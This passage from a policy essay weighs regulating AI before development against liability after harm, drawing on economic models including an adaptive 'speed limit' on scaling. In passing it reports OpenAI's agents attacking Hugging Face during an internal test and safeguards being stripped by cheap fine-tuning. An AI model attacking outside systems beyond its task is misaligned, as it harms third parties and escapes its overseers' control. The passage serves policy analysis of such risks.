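*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that a developer can lose control of a model it never intended to publish, as happened to Meta with LLaMA. It also reports that researchers have removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on a few examples, for as little as $200. A thief may therefore soon be able to remove the safeguards from even a well-protected model. CFG concludes that governments should decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. This would deal with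 theft, but officials would have to recognise a dangerous model before it exists, when they know least about it.

Attacks can also spread faster than officials can act. In 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. A regulator that took three days to restrict an AI model would be too late to stop an attack that spread this fast.

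Encryption is a harder case still. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards in early December 2026, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. An upgrade protects only messages sent afterwards. If a spy agency has stored older messages and later learns to break their encryption, no recall or court judgment can make them secret again.

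By contrast, a model that gives bad tax advice can do considerable damage without causing any of these problems. Victims can discover the mistake and correct their returns, and the company can fix the model or switch it off. Waiting for complaints is reasonable in this case, even if some people lose money first.

### What acting early costs

Restrictions delay benefits as well as harm. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks with Claude Mythos Preview. At that average pace, a four-week delay would have left defenders unaware of about 5,000 of those flaws for another month. Some would have been dangerous only if attackers found them, but an American approval rule would not have stopped attackers with a stolen or foreign model from looking. A rule that keeps a hacking model from everyone can therefore increase *H* for the danger it is meant to reduce.

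Letting chosen defenders have the model first, as Anthropic did, avoids only part of this cost.

Established companies can gain from rules that burden their smaller rivals. An audit costing $5 million is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but takes a third of a startup's $15 million budget. Supporters of early regulation recognise this danger. Anderljung and colleagues list regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulator, as an unanswered question. They also ask how to avoid locking in standards that prove ineffective.

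Politicians can misuse a power to block models in any year, including the nine years in ten when, in the example, no jump occurs. This harm belongs in *F*, though estimates of compliance costs usually leave it out. But waiting does not avoid the problem, because officials without a suitable law may improvise, as they did in June 2026. Abuse depends more on how much discretion officials have than on when they act.

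Record-based regulation can discourage innovation too. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Since companies also change their plans when they expect lawsuits, a fair comparison would count only the additional loss from acting early.

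Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called false alarms. They found only four in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. One of these, the American response to swine flu in 1976, caused some deaths. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and scientists had not settled another third, including mobile phones. Most of the rest had either never led to regulation or involved exchanging one risk for another.

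These results are useful evidence against the view that most precautions are mistakes, but they are less informative about the downsides of precautions. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if there was strong evidence that the danger did not exist, and such evidence is hard to obtain. Their definition also excludes rules that prevented one harm but caused another. In AI, it would exclude a restriction that stops attackers from using a model but also leaves hospitals with unpatched software.

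### Learning by using and learning by waiting

Delay is more valuable if people learn something in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a case in which society learns about a technology's risks over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

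Gans assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technology brings $1 billion of benefits a year but has a 30% chance of also doing $4 billion of damage a year, and that a year of use will reveal whether it is harmful. The expected damage in the first year is $1.2 billion, so the expected net loss is $0.2 billion. In the second year, society keeps the technology only if it is safe, so the expected benefit is 70% of $1 billion, or $0.7 billion. Adopting the technology therefore brings an expected gain of $0.5 billion over the two years.

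If nobody can withdraw the technology, society instead expects to lose another $0.2 billion in the second year, and full adoption is a mistake. Even then, Gans finds that limited use can sometimes be worthwhile for what it reveals.

This is a good argument for releasing ordinary AI products, whose effects depend on how teachers, students or customers respond to them. It is weaker for abilities that testers can find in a laboratory, and Gans finds no reason to release a model early just to learn about those. OpenAI discovered Astra's hacking ability before selling the model, and nobody would release a model to the public to find out whether it can help build a biological weapon.

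### A speed limit with a worst-case guarantee

In practice, people learn about a technology both by doing, as they scale it up, and by waiting, and a company usually learns more than its regulator. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes these features in an economic model where a company chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. Scaling up is irreversible, so learning by doing may expose society to permanent harm, while learning by waiting delays the benefits.

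The company is also more willing to take risks than society is. It might not pay for all the harm it causes, or it might receive an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly how willing the company is to take risks or what the company has privately learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The company faces no tax or penalty for scaling up to the cap. As the regulator learns more, it adjusts how quickly the cap rises.

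Suppose a regulator would, if it controlled the release of a hacking model, give it to 100 organisations in the first month, 1,000 in the second and everyone in the third, as long as no bad news arrived. The regulator then makes these figures the company's limits. If someone bypasses the safeguards in the second month, the regulator can keep the limit at 1,000 until the company fixes them.

The paper's first theorem is that no other policy of the kinds considered gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The proof has two main steps. The first is that the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy could do better than the regulator's own plan. So no policy can guarantee more than that plan would achieve.

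Second, the speed limit always serves society at least as well as the regulator's plan. If the company scales up to the limit every time, society gets exactly what the regulator would have chosen. The company might instead go more slowly because its engineers have found something alarming, or because it wants to see what it learns next month. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason for it to slow down is an even stronger reason for society to want it to.

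*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why the limit should be strict. They consider a company that becomes slightly more confident each time it scales up without a disaster. Its confidence is enough for it to continue, but would not be enough for the regulator. Under a simple tax on development, the company can continue until a disaster happens, and society's possible losses are unbounded. Under a hard limit, the company's confidence in its clean record does not put everyone else at risk.

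According to the second theorem of the 2026 paper, if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to abandon for a clearly better one. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause suggests that this property is valuable.

The result depends on demanding assumptions, including that the regulator wants what is best for society, can observe how far the company has scaled up, and can enforce the limit. The guarantee also does not protect society if the regulator's initial belief about how likely the technology is to be harmful is badly wrong. A regulator that greatly underestimated *p* would set a generous limit and follow it consistently.

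The level is difficult to measure for AI. A cap on training compute would not reliably slow the growth of dangerous abilities, because better algorithms can make a model suddenly more capable with little or no extra compute. Users are easier to count, so the theory fits staged release fairly well. But limits on users would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator would also need to limit development. Developers also cannot publish a model's weights gradually, since the first person to download them can share them with everyone.

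The model has only one company, but real developers have rivals. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American limit that delayed a capability for longer than that might determine who got it first without preventing anyone from getting it. A shorter delay could still help. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result also holds when slower scaling gives people time to reduce the danger, for example by developing vaccines or doing safety research.

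The paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. It also describes the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The current version is dated June 2, 2026, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

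Politicians and companies have begun to discuss similar limits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit among Amodei's principles for legislation. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. The draft SAFE AI Act contains a similar power. Both proposals would restrict the pace of development before anyone had shown harm, though neither is the policy in the theorem.

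### Where each failure is worse

Classifying AI by danger in advance is the worse approach when harm is modest, visible and repairable, and officials can make a company pay for it. Most business uses of AI are like this. Duties imposed in advance on these uses can do more harm than the accidents they prevent, especially if they apply to thousands of companies or keep useful tools from people who need them.

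Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different economic model. Liability after harm does at least as well as taxing technologies known to be harmful, and the tax does at least as well as banning their use, mainly because companies facing liability take account of harm that is still only possible. This ranking applies when a sufficiently improved version of the technology would be worth having despite the harm. Gans finds a stronger case for prohibition when the harm would outweigh the benefits of even an improved version.

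Record-based regulation loses more when the first serious harm could be enormous or permanent, when it spreads before officials can respond, or when attackers can keep using the model after its developer has withdrawn it. All of these conditions apply to a model that can help someone design a pathogen. In such cases, a trigger based on inherent dangerousness may be worth having even if it misses most dangerous models, provided that it imposes moderate duties and catches some of the models capable of such harm.

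The better approach to hacking ability depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. While a model runs only on its developer's computers, officials may be able to stop it within days, so giving defenders a short head start and officials the power to suspend the model might be enough. If the developer plans to publish the weights, officials have to decide beforehand whether the model is safe to release, because suspending it later will not work.
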